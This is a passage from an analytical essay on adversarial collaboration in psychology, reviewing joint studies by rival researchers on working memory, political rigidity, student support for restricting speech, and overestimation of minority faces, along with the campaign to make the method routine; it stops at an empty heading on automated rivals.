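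The group then suggested that people who cannot rehearse turn to memory tricks, which draw on the same long-term memory as arithmetic. Another possibility was that the lists were still too long for the store. They pointed to the 1974 experiments that started their tradition, in which holding three items did not affect people's reasoning but holding six slowed it. If the lists were too long, a test with three letters should show no interference.

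Logie's side kept the claim that several mechanisms support memory, because students still remembered much of the list even while doing sums and saying "ba". They also pointed to the size of the drop in recall. The sums lowered the share of letters recalled by about 10 percentage points in Experiment 1 and 15 in Experiment 2, which is large compared with the differences between students but small compared with how much they still remembered. Doherty and colleagues note that earlier studies from Logie's side had found drops of about this size. Part of the original conflict was therefore over how to describe the same drop, with Logie's side focusing on how much memory remained and the others on how much was lost. But the groups had agreed on a scale beforehand, and by that scale Logie's prediction failed.

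Another argument for separate systems was that students who could hold more letters were not significantly better at the sums in any of the four experiments. The correlations were 0.24, 0.23, 0.20 and 0.01. Pooling them gives about 0.19, which would rarely arise by chance among 192 people, so there is probably a weak relationship, as Logie's group would expect.

Barrouillet and Camos had expected people to divide their attention evenly, so that both tasks would suffer. They now suggested that students gave priority to the sums, because each one appeared on the screen and needed an answer in little more than a second. In their earlier work, they had always excluded participants whose accuracy on the second task fell below about 80%. This had removed only 1% to 8% of participants, which hinted that most people had been giving priority to that task all along.

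This explanation implies that the drop in performance should shift from the letters to the sums if people try harder to remember the letters. It also exposed a gap in the theory, as Barrouillet and Camos acknowledged, because they could not explain what makes attention switch between tasks. WoMAAC's *Research Output*, the project's own list of its work, includes a 2018 poster on this question, in which Belletier, Barrouillet and Camos claim new evidence that people share attention between the tasks voluntarily.

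The joint discussion credits Barrouillet and Camos with predicting that the cost to memory would grow in Experiments 3 and 4. Their recorded predictions do not support this, because they had predicted a medium cost in each of the first three experiments. Only Cowan's group had recorded a prediction that the cost would grow.

Cowan's group changed its account midway through the series. It had assumed that silent rehearsal helps people do arithmetic as well as remember letters, and six of its seven wrong predictions in the first two experiments depended on that assumption. The group dropped it and proposed that arithmetic takes priority for attention. Arithmetic would then displace a fixed number of letters from memory, which is a bigger share of a short list than of a long one. The lists in Experiments 3 and 4 were shorter, at about five letters, so the group predicted a larger drop in memory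 performance and no drop in arithmetic performance.

The loss to memory did grow, but it is more doubtful that the loss was a fixed number of letters. Doherty and colleagues' fitted models imply that students lost about 0.9 of a letter when they also did sums in Experiment 2 and 0.8 in Experiment 4, both of which used spoken letters. The two experiments with letters on the screen agreed less well, with losses of about 0.6 of a letter in Experiment 1 and 1.3 in Experiment 3.

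The prediction about the sums came true in Experiment 3 and failed in Experiment 4. Cowan's group had written beforehand that its theory would need further changes if spoken letters disturbed the arithmetic again. The letters did disturb it, by almost exactly as much as before. The group then suggested that people retrieve the answers to simple sums from long-term memory and can't interrupt the retrieval once it starts. This led to a new prediction, that a second task needing no such retrieval should suffer when people also have to remember letters. The suggestion explains why the sums are usually unaffected, but not why spoken letters disturb them. Doherty and colleagues warn that the experiments with spoken letters also differed in when students started saying "ba".

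### Does age make it harder?

Older adults' performance often drops more than younger adults' when they have to combine two tasks. But *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing* cites a pooled analysis that found little or no age difference in studies that adjusted the difficulty to each person.

Logie's group therefore predicted that doing two tasks at once would lower performance little or not at all at any age, unless someone had dementia or another brain disease. Barrouillet and Camos predicted a drop, but the same one at every age, because the adjustment should cancel out differences in ability. Cowan's group predicted that the tasks would interfere with each other, and that younger people would be better at favouring one task when asked to.

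Rhodes, Jaroslawska and colleagues (2019), in *Storage and processing in working memory*, tested people aged 18 to 81, excluding anyone with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. They used the same letters and sums, and varied the points for each task to influence which one people favoured. The drop in performance from doing both tasks at once grew with age, which fitted only Cowan's theory. But older people were as good as younger people at shifting their priorities, contrary to what Cowan's group had predicted.

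Cowan and colleagues count the second result in favour of both other theories. That seems generous to Logie's theory, because his group had also predicted that people's priorities would not change the cost. The result helps Barrouillet and Camos more, because their explanation of the earlier experiments requires that people can choose which task to protect.

Cowan had sided with Barrouillet and Camos on young adults, but in the ageing study their predictions were closer to Logie's. Cowan and colleagues think this shift shows an advantage of having three theories, because it made the groups think about the details of each one instead of lining up on two sides.

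Successor studies varied the second task. In *What affects the magnitude of age-related dual-task costs in working memory?*, the team replaced the sums with decisions about meaning or position, and older people's performance again fell more than younger people's. An outside study, *Cognitive-Cognitive Dual-task in aging*, found no such difference when the second task was to listen for certain sounds and press a button. It proposes that older people have larger dual-task costs when the second task relies heavily on working memory. The groups kept working together after the grant ended, and in their later paper on different measures of working memory they report that dual-task costs level off in mid-life.

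### Revising a theory or giving it up

None of the groups abandoned its theory. Cowan and colleagues say that their differences remain "rather entrenched", and they did not expect otherwise. They give the example of a psychologist who believes that eyewitnesses are rarely reliable and predicts accurate identifications only under the two easiest kinds of police line-up. If witnesses also do well under the third kind, the psychologist can extend the exception to cover it and keep the theory. Cowan and colleagues think such changes are reasonable as long as they do not become "degenerating" in Lakatos's sense. They add that each theorist will probably see their own changes as progress and a rival's as excuses, so they leave that judgement to other scientists.

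By Lakatos's standard, the revision by Cowan's group did best, because it led to a new prediction about memory that came true twice, although the prediction about sums failed once. Barrouillet and Camos's idea about priorities is testable, and the ageing study gives it some support. Logie's group also made a clear new prediction, but it failed, and the group's next explanation has not yet passed a test of its own.

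Cowan and colleagues also argue that joint data force rival theories to become more alike, since all of them have to explain the same results. In one clear example, Cowan's group predicted a large drop in performance on the sums in Experiment 1 but none in Experiment 3, which had been Logie's prediction from the start. But Barrouillet and Camos moved the other way, from predicting a medium drop to predicting a large one, and Logie stayed about as far from the others on memory as he had been. Because the ten authors mostly write as "we", it is hard to tell how much any one person's confidence changed. Such vagueness is common. When Isch and colleagues surveyed participants about changed beliefs, 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

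Cowan and colleagues suspect that any of the groups, reporting the same results alone, would have slanted the discussion towards its own theory, but they concede that joint work discourages bold arguments. Cowan had met this problem in the 1990s, when a journal editor persuaded him and a critic, Michel Treisman, to run an experiment together. They could not agree on what the results meant, so the editor suggested that they split the discussion section. Cowan thought there was too little space for that, and they compromised on a single text. He and his colleagues remark that the prospect of a prestigious publication made it easier to compromise.

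They approve of the Linda project's rule that each side could add one experiment, but regret that it also tended to end the collaboration. They would apply the rule to each article and plan further articles from the start.

Some of the remaining differences may not be conflicts. Cowan and colleagues point out that a theory of the mind is hard to compare with a theory of brain function, so the two can seem to clash because they explain things at different levels. Their example is the "central executive", the part of the mind that supposedly makes decisions. Logie had proposed retiring the term because it suggests a little person inside the head. Some of his rivals thought he might be denying mental effort, until they heard him talk about "mental effort" in a public lecture. Logie thinks that brain systems working together create the impression of someone in charge. Cowan still writes about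 a decision-maker, but as a placeholder for processes that must in the end follow from physics, chemistry and neurology, so the two are not sure that they disagree.

This cannot excuse the failed predictions about letters and sums, because all three groups were predicting the same test scores. For those tests, the groups agreed on what had happened and trusted the data, which Cowan and colleagues regard as a considerable achievement.

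They also continued to criticise each other's work in print. During the project, Logie published comments on two papers that Cowan had co-written, one of them a list of findings that any theory of working memory should explain. Logie, Camos and Cowan then edited a book together, *Working Memory: State of the Science*, in which each camp has its own chapter.

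## Politically charged questions: belief rigidity, academic freedom and minority faces

Some questions in the social sciences are harder to separate from politics than the one the three working memory groups disputed. When researchers ask whether conservatives are more closed-minded than liberals, or whether left-leaning students want to silence their opponents, their own politics may affect which measure they choose, which examples they show participants, and how large a difference they consider important, even if they are honest. In three recent projects, rivals tried to make these choices together.

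### Who resists evidence?

Since Theodor Adorno's work on the authoritarian personality in 1950, many psychologists have held that conservatism goes with rigid thinking and a need for certainty, a view known as the rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis. Defenders of the symmetry thesis argue that every political group resists information that goes against its side, because human survival long depended on being in good standing with one's group. Others think rigidity is greatest at both political extremes, which offer simple and certain answers.

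*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view, with funding from the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania. A moderator who had not published in support of any of the views and had no part in the design analysed all the data.

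The rivals first had to decide what rigidity is. They cite a review that found 25 definitions and 23 ways of measuring it. Some popular dogmatism questionnaires also contain political content, so a conservative can score as dogmatic partly for holding conservative opinions. The rivals listed 44 measures, rated each one independently, and discarded any that even one of them thought was flawed, mixed up with ideology, or not a measure of rigidity. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

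A partisan team with 44 measures to choose from has a lot of freedom. Suppose liberals and conservatives do not differ, and the team tries 44 unrelated measures with the usual 5% significance threshold. The chance that at least one of them makes conservatives look significantly more rigid is 1 − 0.975⁴⁴, or about 67%. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but a measure with built-in political content will favour one side regardless of chance.

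The choice of claims matters just as much. Suppose everyone shifts 20 points towards a claim that suits their own side and 10 points towards one that doesn't. If researchers use only claims that suit liberals, liberals shift 20 points and conservatives 10, so conservatives look more rigid. With a balanced set, both groups average 15.

The rivals therefore wrote their political statements in pairs. In one pair, the first statement was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. The rivals tested 26 pairs on 2,012 Americans and kept only those in which conservatives tended to believe one statement and liberals the other. They also tested 46 possible sources for the evidence and dropped those that one side trusted much more than the other. All the rivals had to accept every pair and source that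 remained.

In Study 1, run in early 2022, 2,455 people rated the accuracy of one statement from each of four pairs on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read that researchers at a named university had found support for the statement, and rated it again. The updating score is the second rating minus the first, and a low score counts as rigidity. Study 2 followed that summer with 3,726 people and three of the four pairs. It presented the evidence as a blog post and included extra people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative.

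The rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis predicted lower scores for more conservative people, while the symmetry thesis predicted no relationship. The extremes hypothesis predicted lower scores for people further from the centre, which could be true alongside either of the other two predictions.

On every topic, more than half of the participants moved towards the evidence. The table shows how much the score changed for each standard deviation increase in conservatism or extremism, with asterisks marking statistically significant results. Participants rated their own ideology and how warmly they felt about 12 topics such as abortion and patriotism.

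| One standard deviation more | Study 1 | Study 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative by self-rating: in general | −1.47* | −0.67* | −0.95* |
| Conservative by self-rating: social issues | −1.37* | −0.79* | −1.04* |
| Conservative by self-rating: economic issues | −0.63 | −0.60 | −0.63* |
| Conservative feelings about social topics | +0.86 | −0.13 | +0.15 |
| Conservative feelings about economic topics | +0.61 | −0.32 | −0.13 |
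| Extreme by self-rating: in general | −1.41* | −1.24* | −1.53* |
| Extreme by self-rating: social issues | −0.25 | −1.04* | −1.03* |
| Extreme by self-rating: economic issues | −0.45 | −1.49* | −1.34* |

Whether conservatives updated their beliefs less depended on how their politics were measured. People who called themselves conservative updated slightly less, but people with conservative feelings about particular issues did not. In the combined data, extremism had larger effects than conservatism. Where both the far right and the far left differed from the middle, the far right was more rigid in 60% of cases, although the far left was more rigid when the measure was feelings about economic topics.

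How to read the gap between liberals and conservatives also depends on what counts as a large effect. Conservatives shifted about 13% less than liberals in both studies (17.7 points against 20.4, then 12.8 against 14.7). One point looks negligible on a scale from −100 to 100, but people's average shift was only about 13 to 20 points. Compared with the differences between individuals, the gap is small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen liberal would have shifted more than a randomly chosen conservative about 53% of the time.

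Bowes and colleagues report an even smaller gap in their abstract, about 0.05 standard deviations, although it was 0.11 and 0.10 in the separate studies. Pooling probably explains the difference. Everyone shifted less in Study 2, which had a much higher proportion of liberals, so combining the samples lowers the liberal average. Simply pooling the published averages gives a gap of about 0.04. The separate figures are therefore fairer, and they favour the rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis slightly more than the abstract does.

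The rivals chose not to agree in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, because they thought any cut-off would be arbitrary and the earlier literature offered no suitable figure. Afterwards they agreed on the size and direction of every effect. They jointly concluded that moderates were the least rigid and that, if any group was especially rigid, it was the far right. They also agreed that the effects were too small to be of much practical use.

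But the collaborators could not say which theory the results favoured, and printed a case for each. The case for the rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis was that it had passed a stringent test, because the self-ratings pointed the same way in both studies, the materials were balanced, and no result significantly favoured the opposite conclusion. The case for the symmetry thesis was that most of the remaining measures showed nothing and all the effects were close to zero, roughly as it predicts.

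Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), a critical blog post, complains that the discussion sections of such projects are often not decisive. That is true here, and agreeing on a threshold would have helped. The symmetry side would have won the comparison between liberals and conservatives if the rivals had agreed to count only differences of at least 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional minimum for a small effect, and lost it if they had agreed to count any reliable difference.

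Giving every rival a veto also limits the results to one of the 44 measures. Bowes and colleagues admit that this measure has faults. Someone who already believes a statement has little room to raise their rating, and someone who doubts it may raise theirs just to please the researchers. The participants were all Americans in 2022, and nobody checked whether their new beliefs lasted. The rivals suspect that adversarial collaborations will generally find smaller effects than each side's earlier papers, and suggest that other researchers test this. If they are right, part of the earlier evidence for rigidity on the right came from the choice of measure.

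### Why students want talks cancelled

In 2020, Matthias Revers and Richard Traunmüller published a contested study on whether free speech was in danger at a German university. Claudia Diehl and Nils Weidmann disagreed with its conclusions. With Alexander Wuttke as referee, the four designed a new set of experiments, which they report in *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*. Revers and Traunmüller expected students to restrict speech mainly because they reject conservative views. Diehl and Weidmann expected students to care about academic standards and harm to vulnerable groups.

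The first study surveyed 1,003 students in Germany. Each read about four imaginary campus talks, on gender identity, women in science and engineering, disadvantaged minority students, and the Muslim headscarf. The team randomly varied four features of each talk to measure how each one affected students' reactions. Students said whether the university should cancel the talk, withdraw a teaching offer to the speaker, remove the speaker's book from the library, or allow protests.

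The table shows the four preregistered hypotheses and the change in support for each action, in percentage points.

| Change to the talk | Proponents expected | Critics expected | Cancel talk | Withdraw teaching | Remove book | Allow protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative view, not progressive | More support | No change | +31 | +25 | +17 | +21 |
| Journalist's opinion, not professor's research | No change | More support | +7 | +6 | +4 | No change |
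| Speaker recommends a policy | No change | More support | +7 | +5 | +4 | +4 |
| Campus groups criticise the talk | No change | More support | No change | No change | No change | +4 |

The proponents were right about viewpoint by a large margin. The critics were right that students respond to academic standards and policy recommendations, although for the first three actions these effects were less than a quarter as large as the effect of viewpoint. The critics were mostly wrong about complaints from campus groups. In an analysis it had not preregistered, the team found that students applied academic standards and worries about policy only to conservative talks.

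About 70% of the students placed themselves on the left, so a general dislike of opposing views could have produced the same result. The team reweighted the answers to imitate an even split between left and right, and the effects barely changed. They concluded that progressive students were less tolerant of opposing views than conservative students. They also checked whether the paired statements were equally hard for the other side to believe. Only the statements on gender identity and the headscarf were, but the results for those two topics were similar.

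The proponents had decided in advance that 20% support for restrictions would be problematic. When a professor presented research that supported a conservative view, with no policy recommendation and no complaints, 23% of students would cancel the talk, 19% would withdraw the teaching offer, 11% would remove the book and 65% would allow protests. The figures for progressive research were 6%, 4%, 3% and 45%. When the speaker was instead a journalist giving a conservative opinion, with a policy recommendation and complaints from campus groups, 51% would cancel the talk.

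Two of the four figures for conservative research are above the 20% benchmark, and one is just below. The protest figure is the least useful, since it also exceeds 20% for progressive research, and some people would regard a protest as free speech rather than a restriction on it. Without it, only one of the other three figures is above the benchmark. Because the proponents registered the benchmark before seeing the results, they cannot now decide that 11% support for removing books is alarming, and the critics cannot say that the proponents picked 20% to fit the 23%. But only the proponents registered it, so the critics never agreed that 23% would be a problem.

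The critics thought that harm, rather than politics, might explain the effect of viewpoint. A claim that biology determines gender could encourage discrimination against trans people, while the progressive claim may not seem to harm anyone. To test this, the team ran a second study with 1,117 students. They kept the two balanced topics, added Israel and Palestine, and told some students what harm each talk might do. If students already assumed that conservative talks were harmful, a warning should have turned them mainly against progressive talks and narrowed the gap.

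Warnings of harm raised support for cancelling by only four points, and by no more for progressive talks than for conservative ones, so the gap did not narrow. Support was still 20 points higher when the view was conservative. Students were more willing to cancel a professor's conservative research (28%) than a journalist's progressive opinion that came with a warning that it could do harm (16%).

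But the researchers had described harms they chose themselves, and students may have had others in mind. In the third study, 1,233 new students also rated how harmful they found each statement. On average they rated conservative statements a point more harmful than progressive ones, while the team's warnings raised the rating by only half a point. The team then divided the effect of a conservative statement into an indirect part, which passes through perceived harm, and a direct part, which doesn't. The proponents expected only the direct part to be significant, and the critics expected only the indirect part to be.

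Both parts were significant, and they did not differ reliably in size. Perceived harm accounted for 49% to 66% of a conservative view's effect on support for cancelling, depending on the action, and the viewpoint itself accounted for the rest. The team concluded that the evidence supported both sides.

This division is less certain than the other findings because the researchers could randomly assign students a statement but not their opinion of how harmful it was. A student who dislikes a view may call it harmful for that reason, in which case part of what looks like concern for others is viewpoint discrimination. A single rating of harm may also miss some of what worries a student, which would make viewpoint discrimination look larger than it is. The researchers adjusted for students' own politics and found it unlikely that an unmeasured factor explained the part due to harm, but they describe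 perceived harm as a subjective judgement open to ideological bias.

The critics gained most from the third study. Without it, the team would have reported that viewpoint outweighed concern about harm by a wide margin, which was the proponents' original position.

### Estimating minority faces

The third dispute began in the journal *PNAS*. In *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues (2022) ran 12 experiments with 942 participants and argued that people notice members of minorities because they are uncommon, and so overestimate how many there are. In some of the experiments, according to Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are*, people looked at 20 grids of Black and white faces and estimated the proportions. They overestimated the share of Black faces both after each grid and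 at the end.

People overestimate how common many rare things are, including blue marbles among red ones. The contested claim that social knowledge adds to this error rested on an experiment in which white Americans saw grids of faces that were 25% Black or 25% white. They overestimated the minority in both cases, but overestimated Black faces more. Kardosh and colleagues thought this was because Black people are also a minority in American society.

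In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) report that people who learned the true share of a minority were more supportive of policies that promote diversity than people who relied on their own impressions.

Vision researchers at Utrecht University objected that the grids had a white background, against which darker faces stand out. In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* (2022), Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 199 people, using both white and black backgrounds, and found that changing the background reversed the difference. They then replaced the faces with dark and light grey discs, tested 195 people, and got the same pattern. Kardosh's team replied with a preregistered replication of its own result.

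Some algebra shows why neither side could settle the question this way. Let *V* be the extra overestimation of Black faces that comes from how they look on the screen, and *S* the extra overestimation of any group that is a minority in the viewer's own community. The original experiment measured:

*overestimate of Black minority − overestimate of white minority = V + S*

A positive result could come from either term. Gayet and colleagues showed that *V* is real and changes with the background, using discs that had no social meaning. The original experiment is therefore not evidence for *S*, but their result does not show that *S* is zero. Replicating the original experiment would not separate the two terms, because it would measure their sum again.

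One solution is to repeat the comparison in a community where white people are the minority. There, the same difference would be *V − S*. Subtracting this from the first result leaves *2S*, because the visual term cancels if it is the same in both places.

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used a design of this kind in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026). Mellers had arbitrated the Linda and happiness projects. This time the team also used large language models to extract and organise the competing claims, identify the central disagreements, and draft experiments to test them. The human collaborators refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. People therefore made the final decisions about the design, whereas *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing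 Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes a fully automated system, which its developers tested in simulation.

A language model could have a political slant or summarise one camp's argument badly. All four Utrecht critics and three of the five researchers behind the original paper are co-authors, so each camp could object before anyone collected data. Mellers and colleagues suggest that a model can also make the process seem fairer, because the rivals may see it as an impartial observer.

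In the experiments, people overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority in their own community, as Kardosh's side had predicted. This does not make the critics wrong about the background, because the old design could not separate the two causes, which is why the new one was valuable.

The team also measured how confident each camp was in the key hypotheses, and the two camps' confidence converged after they saw the results. This is better evidence of changed minds than the joint discussions in the other two projects, which don't show how much any one author's views changed. The convergence also suggests that the two camps agreed on what the experiments meant, although rivals' views can become closer and still differ.

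Mellers and colleagues do not credit the language models with this, and note that they did not compare their process with an ordinary adversarial collaboration or any other way of resolving disputes. Good design and willing rivals might have been enough without the models. Testing whether the models helped would require running similar disputes with and without them, and comparing how many projects finish and how much the rivals change their views.

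## The campaign to make adversarial collaboration routine in social science

Kahneman wanted adversarial collaboration to become an ordinary part of research. He and his co-authors on the Linda paper had hoped that journal editors would one day require it, and in 2003 he wrote that this was "not a mere fantasy", because editors could easily do so. In 2025, four advocates of the method, Stephen Ceci, Cory Clark, Lee Jussim and Wendy Williams, admitted in American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* that it "remains rare". Clark has led the main organised effort to make it more common.

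### The project at Pennsylvania

Clark, a behavioural scientist, had been studying bias in science. Tetlock had long recommended adversarial collaboration but had never taken part in one, and he suggested it again in a commentary on one of Clark's papers. According to Berger, the two met in January 2021 on a conference panel about political bias in psychology. Their discussions that summer led to the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania.

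The Adversarial Collaboration Project focuses on disputes that influence policy and in which both sides have become entrenched. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which pays for much of this work, says the goal is to make the first projects some of the "most talked-about" in the social sciences this decade.

By July 2022 Clark's ten projects involved researchers from about 30 institutions, with three to ten people on each. By September 2023 her team had helped with about 15 projects, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Adversarial collaboration’ makes feuding scholars work together* (2023). The study of political rigidity was one of them.

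Another collaboration tested accuracy prompts, which ask social media users to judge whether a headline is correct or a source trustworthy. Researchers disagreed about whether the prompts work on right-leaning Americans. The rivals pooled earlier data and analysed them in every way a researcher might choose, a method called multiverse analysis. The prompts worked less well on Republicans only under some choices about how to define partisanship, whom to exclude and which kind of prompt to count.

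A third project examined whether people judge information by its quality or by whether they want to believe it. In the first study, people distinguished good information from bad equally well whether or not they disliked the conclusion, but they rated unwelcome information lower overall. Clark told Berger that both sides were "a little bit right and a little bit wrong", and the rivals began designing a second study.

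The project also gives an annual award to a pair of early-career researchers who disagree. According to the Adversarial Collaboration Project's *Announcements*, Maximilian Primbs and Paul Connor won the 2023 award to test the "Bias of Crowds" model, in which implicit bias is a feature of situations more than of individuals. Shauna Bowes, who led the rigidity study, and Jonah Koetke won the 2024 award for a project on intellectual humility and receptivity to conspiracy theories.

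### Why preregistration cannot fix a bad measure

Many psychologists now preregister their studies and share their data. In *Keep your enemies close*, Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) argue that these reforms still let researchers pick whichever definition of a concept protects their theory. For example, a team that wants to show that conservatives are dogmatic can preregister a questionnaire that makes them look dogmatic.

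The American Scientist article describes this as the difference between reliability and validity. A result is reliable if other people get it again with the same methods, and valid if it means what the researchers say it means. Suppose liberals and conservatives are equally dogmatic, but a dogmatism questionnaire includes some conservative opinions, which raises conservatives' average score by 0.2 standard deviations. A study of 100 people from each group has about a 29% chance of finding a significant difference, and a study of 1,000 from each has over a 99% chance. A large preregistered study would therefore find the false difference almost every time, and so would exact replications.

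A rival on the team could reject the questionnaire before anyone used it, as the rivals in the rigidity study did with 43 of their 44 measures. Clark told Times Higher Education that adversarial collaboration also stops people from running 120 analyses and reporting only those that support their hypothesis, but preregistration already does much to prevent that.

Registered reports let a hostile reviewer provide part of the benefit of adversarial collaboration. The journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the researchers collect data. A critic who reviews the plan can point out a biased measure, but the researchers need only persuade the editor that the critic is wrong, whereas a co-author can refuse to go ahead. Ceci, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial collaboration: An undervalued approach in behavioral science*, recommend using both registered reports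 and adversarial collaboration. The journal's provisional acceptance also protects rivals whose result is complicated and might seem dull to reviewers.

Deborah Mayo, whose idea of a severe test the campaigners borrow, agrees that open science is not enough. But Mayo (2025), in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, points out that researchers disagree about what a good test is. For some, a favourable likelihood ratio is enough, while Mayo also asks whether the researchers could easily have obtained the result by trying many analyses. Rivals who differ on this can agree on every detail of an experiment and still dispute how strong the evidence is. Mayo has invited three Bayesian critics, including Eric-Jan Wagenmakers from the eye-movement project, to work out with her why they disagree.

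### Endorsements and changed rules

Clark, Costello and colleagues want journals to build adversarial collaboration into peer review. In American Scientist, Ceci and his co-authors also propose special article tracks in journals, special funding for controversial questions, and a bonus on top of ordinary grants for researchers who work with opponents. They want someone to check later whether joint studies are more reliable and valid. In a thread, Clark also asked employers to reward participation, but she did not say how hiring committees should do so.

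| Proposal | What had changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Editors require critics and their targets to try working together | No journal appears to have adopted this |
| Journals create a special article track | One journal invited papers for a collection, under its ordinary review policies |
| Funders create special tracks or bonuses | Private grants and a small award at Pennsylvania; no general scheme appears to exist |
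| Employers reward participation | No scheme appears to exist |
| Researchers check whether joint studies are better | A survey of participants, which records their opinions |

The journal in the table is *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Call for Papers* asks particularly for replications in which one side expects the original result to hold up and the other does not. It refers interested researchers to the Pennsylvania project for advice and possible funding. The journal still listed the invitation among the association's *Current Announcements* in August 2026.

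The Association for Psychological Science's *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science Submission Guidelines* list adversarial collaborations among the multi-laboratory studies that the journal publishes. This is the closest thing to a permanent rule, but it only means that the journal welcomes such papers, not that rivals have to collaborate.

Several recent publications endorse adversarial collaboration. Nature declared in the subtitle of its editorial *Make science more collegial* (2025) that the time for the method "has come". *From rivals to partners* (2025) recommends it to ecologists and evolutionary biologists. In June 2026 Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes diversity of viewpoint in universities, published a practical guide, *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026). The group suggests trying the method on new theories as well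 as old disputes, so that researchers find a theory's weaknesses before they build on it. These publications may persuade individual researchers to try the method, but a psychologist who prefers to publish a hostile critique can still do so, much as in 2003.

### Cost

In slides for a talk, Clark (2022) said that adversarial collaborations are harder, take longer and are more likely to derail than ordinary projects. She advised choosing the rival carefully. But she argued that in return for the extra effort, scientists would correct their errors sooner and waste less time on dead ends.

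Nobody has measured whether adversarial collaboration saves more time than it takes. Participants in the Pennsylvania survey mostly found their projects harder than usual but thought the results were better. Isch and colleagues warn that the extra rigour may slow science down overall, and they describe the method as a targeted strategy for selected debates. Clark co-wrote that paper, but in 2022 she told Berger that scholars who care about truth should collaborate whenever their research contradicts someone else's.

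The narrower recommendation is more realistic. The 2024 paper by Ceci and his co-authors lists 60 debates that would benefit from adversarial collaboration, and Clark called even that a drop in the bucket. Her team helped with about 15 projects in a little over two years. At that rate, it would need about nine years to start on 60.

### Unwilling rivals

Chris Ferguson, a psychologist who has taken part in a couple of adversarial collaborations, doubts that the people who most need the method will use it. In the Unsafe Science exchange with Clark and Jussim, he said that scholars in many fields have worked hard to destroy each other, and that expecting them to spend years together is "fantasy". His own projects worked best with people who liked each other and did not mind being wrong. He also said academic publishing depends on the fear of humiliation, and that editors had largely confirmed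 to him that hostile exchanges attract readers.

Jussim conceded that Ferguson was mostly right about what will happen, but replied that he and his co-authors were arguing about what scientists should do. He added that campaigners for open data and preregistration were also ignored for years before many psychologists adopted their reforms.

Jussim's own experience supports Ferguson's point about temperament. In 2005, a team led by Robert McCrae reported that national stereotypes are completely inaccurate, while Jussim had found that many other social stereotypes are fairly accurate. McCrae invited him to collaborate, and Jussim accepted partly because the invitation suggested goodwill. Their joint work found that sex and age stereotypes were highly accurate and confirmed that national ones were almost completely inaccurate. Both men had been right about the stereotypes they had studied, so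 neither had to change his view much.

In American Scientist, Ceci and his co-authors give reluctant rivals an incentive to take part. If they refuse, someone with less at stake may take their place and defend their work less diligently. Isch and colleagues similarly suggest recruiting a proponent's more distant collaborators. Using substitutes could get more projects started, but the method relies on rivals who are highly motivated to find flaws in each other's tests. If a half-hearted substitute loses, the absent proponent can fairly say that a better advocate would have objected to the design.

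Tetlock expects adversarial collaboration to be hardest where researchers are tied to political constituencies, because the two sides may fear different mistakes. Suppose one researcher thinks acting on a false claim is nine times as bad as ignoring a true one. That researcher should act only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be true, since 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Another researcher, who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, should act if the likelihood is above 50%. A joint study could convince both that the claim is 80% likely to be true, and they would still recommend opposite policies. Tetlock told Berger that this is a moral commitment and that he was not sure how to get past it. Heterodox Academy also expects less from the method when a dispute is about values, unless the rivals can find a factual claim within it.

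### Two sides and one experiment

One participant told Isch and colleagues that the method "pushes the idea that there are two (and only two) 'sides' to an argument". That is a fair criticism of a project with two camps and a single test, but the format allows more than two views. The working memory project and the rigidity study each compared three. Isch and colleagues reply that many theories in social science hold only under some conditions, so rivals should expect to refine the debate more often than win it.

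Debrouwere and Rosseel (2022) raise a more fundamental objection in *The Conceptual, Cunning, and Conclusive Experiment in Psychology*. They argue that psychologists have copied from physics the ideal of an ingenious experiment that decides between theories, and that this ideal has produced uninformative and frivolous studies. Isch and colleagues cite them for the more modest point that one crucial experiment can rarely separate competing theories in a complex field. Ceci and his co-authors accept this point and would compare how often each theory's predictions succeed over many studies.

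But Debrouwere and Rosseel go further and call psychology "fundamentally incompatible" with hypothesis-driven theoretical science. They think this undermines the logic of preregistration, replication and stricter statistics. If they are right, testing two psychological theories against each other is the wrong kind of study, and doing it better or more often would not help much. The objection is weaker against projects that try to find out when an effect occurs. For example, Latham and Erez found that how an experimenter explains a goal matters, and that finding does not depend on either of their theories.

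### Larger experiments

Rivals who want to know when an effect occurs could test many conditions at once. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that psychologists cannot combine the results of experiments run one at a time, because the experiments differ in too many ways. They propose integrative experiments, in which researchers list the ways a study could vary and then sample widely from the possible combinations (the "design space").

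In *Assume a can opener*, Clark, Isch and colleagues (2024) propose adding rival teams, each of which would identify the parts of the design space where its theory best explains the results. The Linda project, for example, used three main wordings, three numbers of filler items and two sketches, which make 18 combinations. Its three experiments covered 16 of them. If the teams had started with all 18, Kahneman could have claimed the combinations with fillers and Hertwig those without.

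Neither man knew beforehand that fillers would matter, however, and an experiment can reveal the effect of a condition only if someone thinks of varying it. Rivals are useful because they think of different conditions. But each added condition requires many more students. With 40 students for each of the 18 combinations, the grid needs 720, and any further condition with two versions doubles that. It would be sensible to add a condition that varies whether students rank the categories before estimating. In 2001 only the students who saw five fillers ranked them first, so their results cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the fillers.

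### Automated rivals

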